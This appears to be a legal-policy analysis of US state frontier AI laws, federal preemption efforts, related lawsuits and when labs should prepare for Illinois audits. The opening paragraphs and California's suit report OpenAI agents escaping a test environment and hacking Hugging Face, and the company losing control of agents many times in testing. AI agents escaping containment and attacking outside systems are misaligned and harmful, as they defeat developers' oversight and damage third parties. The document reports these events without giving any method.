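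In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, although it looked like the sort of event the law was written for (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, and a cyberattack would normally have to cause over $1 billion in damage. The clause on deceptive models is the closest fit, but it requires deception aimed at the developer's own controls and a demonstrated rise in catastrophic risk. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over his earlier bill had been a mistake.

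The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lab that had already paid to comply might well make such a request, but OpenAI also had an embarrassing incident to answer for, so its change of position is weak evidence that complying had made it more favourable to state regulation. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

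Much of what SB 53 has produced is still confidential. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it has received many reports or none. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats basic questions as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General had apparently not sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company.

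### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but not under SB 53. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices by any business, and the state's public nuisance law, which deals with conduct that endangers the community at large.

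Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In the complaint, he also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

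Bonta probably used the older laws partly because the state had already said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Another likely reason is that SB 53 provides for civil penalties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. He seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). It would take 400 such violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the court-ordered changes probably matter more to both sides than the penalties.

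SB 53 could still come into the case. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on the violation of another statute, and Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring it promised in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 penalises developers for breaching their own frameworks, which is close to what Bonta alleges here, though his main argument is that OpenAI's assurances misled the public.

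The suit makes SB 53's survival somewhat less important to a lab deciding whether to prepare. If Congress preempted the frontier safety laws but left general consumer protection and nuisance law alone, a lab that broke its published promises could still end up in court. Internal controls that make staff keep those promises would then remain more useful than a lab might have assumed in 2025. So would incident records, since a state can demand them whether or not it has a law on frontier AI. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI and complains that it answered with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. The suit adds much less to the value of auditor contracts, because neither consumer protection nor nuisance law requires an audit, although a favourable one might help a company defend its conduct.

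## The December 2025 executive order and the court challenges

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, shortly after House Republicans gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill. The order cannot displace state law by itself, so it directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and their own rules. Labs need to judge how likely these measures are to remove a disclosure or audit duty.

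*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's official text in the Federal Register, gives three reasons for acting: 50 different sets of rules burden start-ups, some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and some state laws reach beyond state borders. The only state law it names is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

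| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None |
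| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | Start within 90 days of the Commerce list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None |

Section 9 rules out any right to enforce the order against the government, so a lab that opposes a state law cannot sue to make an agency meet its deadline.

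### The litigation task force

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The Department of Justice's founding memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), names the Attorney General or a designee as chair and draws members from offices including the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) notes that challenging state AI laws is the task force's "sole responsibility".

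The order suggests two main arguments for these lawsuits, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The second is hard to use against a frontier safety law because no federal regulation governs how labs manage catastrophic risk, which leaves little for the state law to conflict with. But the order also allows challenges to laws that are "otherwise unlawful". LawAI reads this as permission for the department to use any other legal basis it can find, and the department used one in Colorado.

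By early December 2026, the department had joined one lawsuit against a state AI law, in Colorado, and backed another in Minnesota. It had apparently not sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued first in both Colorado and Minnesota. xAI, a frontier lab itself, has challenged at least three state AI laws in court, but apparently not SB 53. Either its lawyers think the case would be weak or the company finds SB 53 easy to comply with. Both explanations should make other labs more confident that the law will last.

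The department announced another AI task force in November 2026. This one has a different job, which is to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The Commerce list

Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to identify at least two kinds of state law. The first kind requires AI models to alter "truthful outputs", which is how the administration describes Colorado's law. The second may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. The administration would presumably put SB 53 and the RAISE Act in this second category if it wanted to list them. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, names transparency requirements among the probable targets. Morrison Foerster (2025) was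 less sure which laws would appear, and its recent examples were California's SB 243 and a New York law on AI companions, not the frontier laws.

Accounts conflict on whether Commerce published the list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives a publication date of 11 March and reports that the list includes Colorado's act and SB 53. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), written more than six weeks later, describes the evaluation only as having been due by 11 March. A reporter covering a federal attack on Colorado's law would probably have mentioned an official list that included it. Without a Commerce document to confirm the wiki's version, it is more likely that the department missed its deadline and still had not published the list by late April. Whether it did so later remains unsettled.

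A lab therefore has no good reason to assume that SB 53 was listed. The RAISE Act does not appear to have been listed either. The Illinois legislature did not pass its audit law until the summer, so a March list could not have included it.

A listed law would stay in force, so listing would also matter less to a lab than it might seem. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes Commerce first picking the laws and then referring them to the Justice Department, but section 3 does not restrict the task force to listed laws. The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline do depend on the list, so neither could take effect as the order intended if Commerce never published it.

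### Broadband grants

The order's funding condition uses the BEAD broadband programme, which Senator Cruz had also tried to use for the moratorium. It covers "non-deployment" funds, meaning money left over after states have paid to build their networks. S&P Global put the amount at stake in the billions.

The federal government may attach conditions to grants only if Congress sets them or has given an agency the power to do so. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court also required conditions to be clear and to relate to the purpose of the spending. A duty to publish an AI safety framework has no obvious effect on laying broadband cable. The order's drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, since they told Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects and to withhold money only as far as federal law allows. A state would also point out that the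 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an AI condition on broadband money from the budget bill.

It is unclear whether Commerce issued the notice or any state lost money. The threat did not stop states from legislating. New York completed the RAISE Act amendments in March 2026, and a few months later Illinois went further than either California or New York.

For other grants, the order tells agencies to consider asking a state with an offending law for a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasts. The order does not require the state to repeal the law or forgive violations committed during that time. A lab that stopped complying could therefore face penalties for those violations once the grant ended, unless the agreement ruled this out.

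### The FCC, the FTC and Congress

Section 6 is the only part of the order that directly targets reporting and disclosure, so on paper it is the biggest threat to SB 53. An FCC standard could preempt state disclosure rules if the commission had the authority to issue one. But Congress set up the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and has not asked it to oversee the safety of AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court let the commission repeal its net neutrality rules but did not let it bar states from adopting their own, partly because the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed for such a ban. The FCC's authority over AI models is probably even weaker. The commission had apparently not begun the proceeding by December 2026, and without a Commerce list it had no deadline for doing so.

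If the FCC adopted a standard and courts upheld it, a lab could reuse most of its work on frameworks and transparency reports. The Illinois audit requirement might well survive, because a company can obey a federal disclosure rule and still undergo an audit. California could designate a suitable FCC incident-reporting rule under SB 53's equivalence clause.

The FTC's task rests on a more unusual theory. If a state makes a company change a truthful answer into a false one, the company cannot obey both the state and the federal law against deceiving consumers. A court would first have to find that the state law requires deception, and an FTC policy statement would not bind the court because it only gives the agency's view of the law. The theory doesn't fit the frontier laws, because they do not prescribe what a model's answers should be, and SB 53 itself prohibits false statements about catastrophic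 risk.

In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that used similar reasoning. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

Section 8 led to a legislative framework in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats the framework as part of the same campaign as the order. The order told the framework's drafters not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety was not among these exceptions, though the drafters could add others. The exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress and do not restrict the task force, so ZwillGen's description of child safety as exempt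 from the federal preemption effort generally is too broad.

### *xAI v. Colorado*

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for instance in hiring. Companies also had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June.

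xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under four parts of the Constitution: the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's opinions. It also called key terms too vague and accused the state of burdening interstate commerce, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

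The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department's complaint relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and did not argue that federal law preempted Colorado's. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), the department argued that the state was making developers discriminate by favouring "preferred demographic characteristics over accurate and merit-based outputs".

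One likely reason for this choice is procedural. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private equal-protection suit about race, sex or religion after certifying that the case is of general public importance. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a certificate for the Colorado case on the day of the filing. A preemption argument would not have given the department that right and would have been hard to make without a federal AI law.

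Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in a 24 April motion asking the court to pause the case. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes his commitment not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. The motion also included a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, according to The Denver Gazette.

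The order that followed on 27 April protects more companies than that promise would have. In *Minute Order*, magistrate judge Chung (2026) barred Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The wording does not limit this to violations by xAI, and the order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

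Legislators then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which they introduced on 1 May and passed on 9 May. The governor signed it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what they dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Under the new law, companies that use automated tools to make important decisions about people must tell those people, explain unfavourable outcomes, and let them correct errors and seek human review. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $20,000, according to the National Law Review.

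Colorado had already been trying to rewrite the law for months when xAI sued, so the repeal cannot simply be credited to the lawsuit. A working group set up by the governor had published a narrower plan on 17 March, three weeks before the suit. Legislators had still not introduced a bill when StateScoop covered the joint motion in late April. The federal intervention may have hurried them, but so would the end of the session in mid-May.

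The case has not ended. Weiser's office published draft rules in August, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a hearing for 26 October. The rules were still in draft that day. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the court's order should prevent enforcement for some time afterward. If Weiser adopted final rules on 31 December, for example, xAI would have until 28 January to file its request, and the court would then need time to rule. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether either version of the law was constitutional.

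Colorado never implemented its 2024 law, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, so companies that delayed their preparations saved money. A company that had built an impact-assessment programme solely for Colorado lost its legal reason for having one, but record-keeping stayed useful because the replacement law requires companies to keep records for three years. A frontier lab's records would likewise keep more of their value than its auditor contract if a state dropped an audit duty. Colorado's own legislators removed the impact-assessment duty, not Congress or a court, as with the audit duties that California and New York dropped.

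### Which arguments work against safety laws

The Justice Department's equal-protection argument does not apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act because none of them requires a lab to consider race or sex. The department therefore could not use the Civil Rights Act to join a lab's lawsuit against these laws, but it could file its own suit or submit a brief supporting the lab.

xAI's claim that building a model is a form of expression does not carry over well either. Colorado's law arguably required developers to change how their models treated people. The frontier laws let a lab choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and then hold it to what it has published.

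The stronger First Amendment argument is that the state is forcing companies to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are usually lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its own services, but they are stricter when the subject is controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A lab could argue that catastrophic risk from AI is just as contested, and that writing a framework forces it to accept the state's view that the danger is real. California could answer that it only asks companies to describe their own practices. That answer seems convincing for test results and the use of outside evaluators, but less so for a lab's opinion about how likely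 a disaster is.

The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025. The trial court refused a preliminary injunction, and Jenner & Block reported in the spring that xAI had appealed. An appeals court ruling would bind the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53 in California. If xAI won, SB 53's publication duties would be less likely to survive. The ruling would matter much less for incident reports and the confidential summaries that labs send to the state, because SB 53 lets its other provisions stand if a court strikes one down.

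An audit duty is harder to attack as compelled speech because most of it is conduct. The lab hires an auditor and opens its records, and the auditor writes the report. Vagueness is a more promising argument. xAI complained that Colorado's key terms were unclear, and a lab could say the same of the unnamed auditing standards in the Illinois act. This argument would weaken once a regulator or the first few auditors settled on standards.

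The Commerce Clause applies to all these laws, but for the reasons Bullock gives above, it is a weaker basis for a challenge than the order implies. The strength of a challenge also depends on the kind of duty. If a state required labs to change a model before release, the change would in practice reach customers everywhere, whereas requiring a published framework or an audit does not change the product sold in other states.

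### Complying while a law is under challenge

A state AI law remains enforceable during a lawsuit unless a court blocks enforcement or the state agrees to hold off. If a company stops complying and the challenge fails, the state can seek penalties for the whole period of noncompliance.

xAI is in this position in Minnesota. The state banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The ban started on 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later, nearly three months after the governor had signed the law. The judge refused on 31 July because the delay suggested that any harm was not immediate, as the title of Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) puts rather more bluntly.

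The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge still refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because of xAI's delay, and did not consider whether the law was constitutional. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI appealed the same day. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. The harm done by sexualised images contributed much to that finding, and a missing safety report might not weigh as heavily.

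The ruling on delay matters more to frontier labs. A lab that puts off both its preparation and its lawsuit risks having a judge hold the late filing against it, which would leave it without an injunction and unable to comply. A lab that wants to challenge the Illinois audit duty should therefore sue well before 2028. But if it has already hired an auditor, it will find it harder to show that the duty threatens it with serious harm.

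Even a successful lawsuit may protect only the company that brought it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for everyone when relief for the people who sued would be enough. If one lab won an injunction against SB 53, California could probably still enforce the law against other labs. Those labs could bring their own cases, or a trade association could sue for its members. Because there are so few large frontier developers, this limit on injunctions would be mostly an inconvenience.

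An appeals court may also reverse an injunction, perhaps a year after a lab relied on it to stop publishing its transparency reports. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the state could then penalise the lab for that year, and justices disagreed about it in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). A careful lab would keep the underlying records and test results so that it could publish quickly and argue that it had acted in good faith.

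The Colorado order is safer than an ordinary injunction in that it protects conduct up to a cut-off date, not just the company's position while the case continues. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also interprets the order to mean that violations before that date will not lead to penalties or investigation. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so private plaintiffs cannot get around the order. But other companies have no control over the case. If xAI dropped it, the ruling that sets the cut-off date might never come, and Colorado could ask the court to lift the order.

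Informal promises give less protection. Weiser's office has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust to the new law. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions or define those violations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. A frontier lab should be similarly wary if a state official hints that enforcing a disputed audit duty will not be a priority.

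The two-period model gives a rough estimate of how much a possible injunction should change a lab's plans. In the base case, a lab should make an investment with no other use early if the chance of needing it is above 56%. Suppose the lab sees a 30% chance of a court order that would spare it the penalties and the rush if the law survived. The expected cost of penalties and delay falls from $3 million to $2.1 million, the expected premium for rushing falls from 50% to 35%, and the threshold rises to 64%. For a system that keeps 90% of its value, the threshold rises only from 11% to 15%. A possible injunction could therefore justify waiting to sign an auditor contract only if the lab was already close to undecided, and it would almost never justify waiting to set up incident reporting.

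An injunction against SB 53 would not stop lawsuits based on older, general laws, such as California's suit against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under general laws on unfair and deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that all eight allege the company marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not entitled to.

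## The 2026 audit laws in Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026, nearly seven months after Executive Order 14365, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It made Illinois the first state to require frontier labs to hire outside auditors. In September California enacted two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires labs to be audited.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

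Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The Illinois audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The deadline for reporting incidents and the protection for whistleblowers fall outside it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations generally, which is a little too broad. An auditor will still see much of how a lab handles incidents, because the lab's framework must cover this and the lab must follow its framework.

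The Act does not prescribe any test of a model or set a pass mark. It gives the auditor access to "materials" but does not mention access to the model itself. The Washington Examiner headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* could therefore mislead readers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) more accurately describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. If a lab's framework promises only in-house tests, the auditor cannot demand outside ones.

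The audit works as follows:

1. The lab chooses an auditor that meets the Act's rules on competence and financial independence. The state does not license or approve auditors.
2. The two agree on terms. The lab pays, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The lab may also impose security rules, such as a ban on removing documents.
3. The auditor examines all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the Act.
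4. The lead auditor signs a report on the lab's compliance and internal controls. It must also recommend improvements, describe the audit's methods, list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

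The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and does not specify what period the first one must cover. The framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have no record of compliance with an Illinois framework to examine. The auditor could examine a year of transparency reports, however, because that duty starts when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first informative audit reports will probably appear in late 2028 or early 2029.

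A lab that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. Breaking the framework is also a violation. An unfavourable report is not, but if it describes a serious departure from the framework, it could supply much of the evidence for a case.

The Act does not stop a lab from releasing models while its audit is overdue, so a lab would have to hold back a model only if it had promised to do so or its customers insisted. A late audit would therefore cost less than in the worst case considered earlier. If a $1 million fine replaced the $3 million cost of penalties and delay in the two-period model, the threshold for an investment with no other use would rise from 56% to 62.5%.

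### The condition on federal standards

The Illinois federal equivalence clause covers the whole Act, while California's covers only incident reporting. If a clause this broad had carried no further condition, a lab might have argued that following a federal reporting rule exempted it from the audit.

The Illinois legislature prevented this by requiring the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California and New York have no such condition. The federal audits must cover the lab's incident reporting and its assessments of catastrophic risk, so in this respect they would have to go further than the audit Illinois requires.

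An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A voluntary review would not meet the condition, but Latham & Watkins think a federal framework could qualify if the administration required audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Until then, a lab can avoid the Illinois audit only if Congress, a court or the state removes the duty.

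### How the start date moved to 2028

The bill moved quickly. On 11 May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first AI text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the contents of an unrelated bill. That version would have started audits on 1 January 2027, less than six months after Pritzker signed the bill. Her second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, moved the framework and audit requirements to 2028 and added most of the rules on auditors.

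| | Draft of 11 May | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| How auditors must work | "Best practices" | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Must have worked with experts in frontier model safety |
| Financial ties between lab and auditor | No rule | Prohibited |
| Lab's security rules for auditors | Not mentioned | Allowed |
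| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after receipt |
| What the lab can hide from the state | Only what federal law requires | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Audits in a federal standard | Not needed | Needed |

These changes made the auditor more credible but gave the state less information. Officials could have asked for an almost complete report under the May draft, but the enacted law lets a lab withhold trade secrets even from the Attorney General, who may then have to rely on the auditor's judgement about the redacted material.

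Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step*, reported that the amendments followed requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Schweikert does not say who wanted which change. The competence rules address a complaint from the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, who had told a committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Labs benefit most obviously from the security rules and redactions. The later date helped everyone who had to prepare, including the emergency management agency, which must set up the reporting system.

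LegiScan's legislative record, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. Curran became a co-sponsor. According to Capitol News Illinois, Pritzker said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing it. From late May, labs therefore had little reason to doubt that Illinois would enact the audit requirement. The votes also make Illinois less likely to repeal the duty, as Colorado did with its impact assessments, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about what Congress and the courts will do.

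### Why Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill

Both companies testified in favour of the bill. Schweikert reported that OpenAI told legislators it would help create a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. In ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, an OpenAI spokesperson also praised the bill for setting clear expectations on safety and incident reporting. A lab can meet nearly all of the duties that the three states share with one programme.

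Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, argued that the bill formalised several things that leading labs already did voluntarily. That gives a lab good reason not to object to the framework and the transparency reports, but less reason to accept the annual audit, which no state had required before.

The companies may have had other motives. A state law they had helped shape could become a model for Congress, and an audit that applies to every large developer imposes costs on their competitors too. An audit against a lab's own framework is also much easier for the lab to accept than a test its model must pass.

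Their support is weak evidence that either company was ready for an audit. An endorsement required little of them in May 2026, when the audit duty was more than a year and a half away. Anthropic also contributed to a set of amendments that included the delay, and there is no sign that it opposed the later date. A lab that had already prepared and wanted an advantage over its rivals would have had reason to defend the 2027 start date.

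### The objections

Most technology lobbyists opposed the bill. The trade association NetChoice called the audit an impossible burden in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier model safety. TechNet, another industry group, still objected after the competence rules were added. Its representative Ninia Linero told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

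This is the best argument against the law, but it applies more to auditing whether a model is safe than to auditing whether a company kept its promises. An auditor can tell from records whether a lab ran the assessments it promised before a release. It is harder to judge whether senior safety staff have real authority, or when a partial failure still counts as "substantial" compliance, and competent auditors could disagree about either. NetChoice also overstated its case in places. It warned of $3 million penalties, although a first violation carries at most $1 million, and it criticised the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which does not appear in the enacted law.

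Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that audits were too expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. But companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit, and those above that figure can afford lawyers. Kudon replied that $500 million is not much in an industry growing this fast, an argument that will get stronger as more companies pass that figure. He also feared that the law would apply to small companies that adapt open models trained by others. It may, because the computing used for the original training counts towards the 10^26 threshold, but these companies would have only the lighter duties, such as a basic transparency report.

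Kudon's complaint about uniformity is more persuasive. He said the audit requirement broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. The requirement does add a cost that the other two states do not impose, but it doesn't conflict with their laws, and a lab needs only one audit programme to satisfy all three.

Other critics thought the requirements too modest. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the bill a positive step with a low baseline, and worried that modest standards might become the long-term norm. Each lab writes its own framework, and selects and pays its auditor. The Act does not require labs to rotate auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the report limits this problem, but only if the redactions leave enough for outsiders to judge the auditor's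 work.

### California's verification organisations and auditor registry

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Ramos reported that the governor's office described them as the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. The laws mostly set out how the state will decide who is qualified to do this work and what rules those people must follow, and neither contains detailed auditing standards yet.

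SB 813 creates a class of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. According to the bill text in *SB 813* (2026), a record kept by the news organisation CalMatters, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for approving them by 1 January 2028. It must consider the assessors' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Labs that take part can therefore influence how assessors work before any lab has to hire one.

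The law states that developers do not have to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Earlier versions offered legal protection to those that did. In one, a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have had a defence to liability. In a later one, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the enacted version, an audit performed to an identified standard is only relevant to such a lawsuit, not conclusive. A lab facing claims like California's against OpenAI might still want an audit, but it has much less incentive to get one than it would have had under the earlier versions.

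AB 1405 regulates auditors instead of labs. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, two years later than an earlier version required. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

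Registered auditors cannot audit their own work, including controls they designed for the client. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while employed by the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors must disclose any important gaps in the access they received and keep their evidence for ten years. Licensed accountants can generally follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

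AB 1405 does not make clear whether an auditor hired for the Illinois audit would need to register. It does not define "state law", though it has auditors list the California laws under which they work, which suggests the term means California law. But an auditor checking a San Francisco lab's framework for Illinois would examine much the same controls that California's SB 53 requires. AB 1405 also exempts audits required by statutes that become operative before its "effective dates". The Illinois audit would be exempt if that phrase means the start of the ban on unregistered auditors in 2029, but not if it means the date AB 1405 takes effect, presumably January 2027.

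A lab can avoid most of this uncertainty at little cost by choosing an auditor willing to register and hiring a different firm to design its controls. Illinois prohibits financial interests between a lab and its auditor but does not expressly prohibit auditors from reviewing their own work. A lab that used one firm in 2028 to design its controls and audit them might need a new auditor in 2029.

### When a lab has to start

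Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one, so they can find and fix problems. Latham & Watkins advises labs to start identifying auditors now because few firms are likely to qualify. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Firms that already audit cybersecurity could perhaps acquire the missing expertise before 2028. These law firms sell compliance advice and so benefit when labs start early, but the dates also justify an early start.

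The table counts back from 1 January 2028. It allows a lab three months to choose an auditor and agree on access, three months for the trial, and six months to correct faults and use the new controls in one or two model releases. These periods are illustrative because no lab has yet gone through an audit under the Act.

| Date | Legal deadlines | Preparation with a trial audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois transparency reports, incident reports and company disclosure statement; New York's RAISE Act | Begin keeping evidence for the auditor and looking for one |
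| 1 April 2027 | None | Begin the trial audit |
| 1 July 2027 | None | Begin correcting faults |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework and annual audit; California's criteria for verification organisations | Have an auditor under contract |
| 1 January 2029 | California's auditor registry; first annual report by Illinois's emergency management agency | Check whether the auditor has registered |

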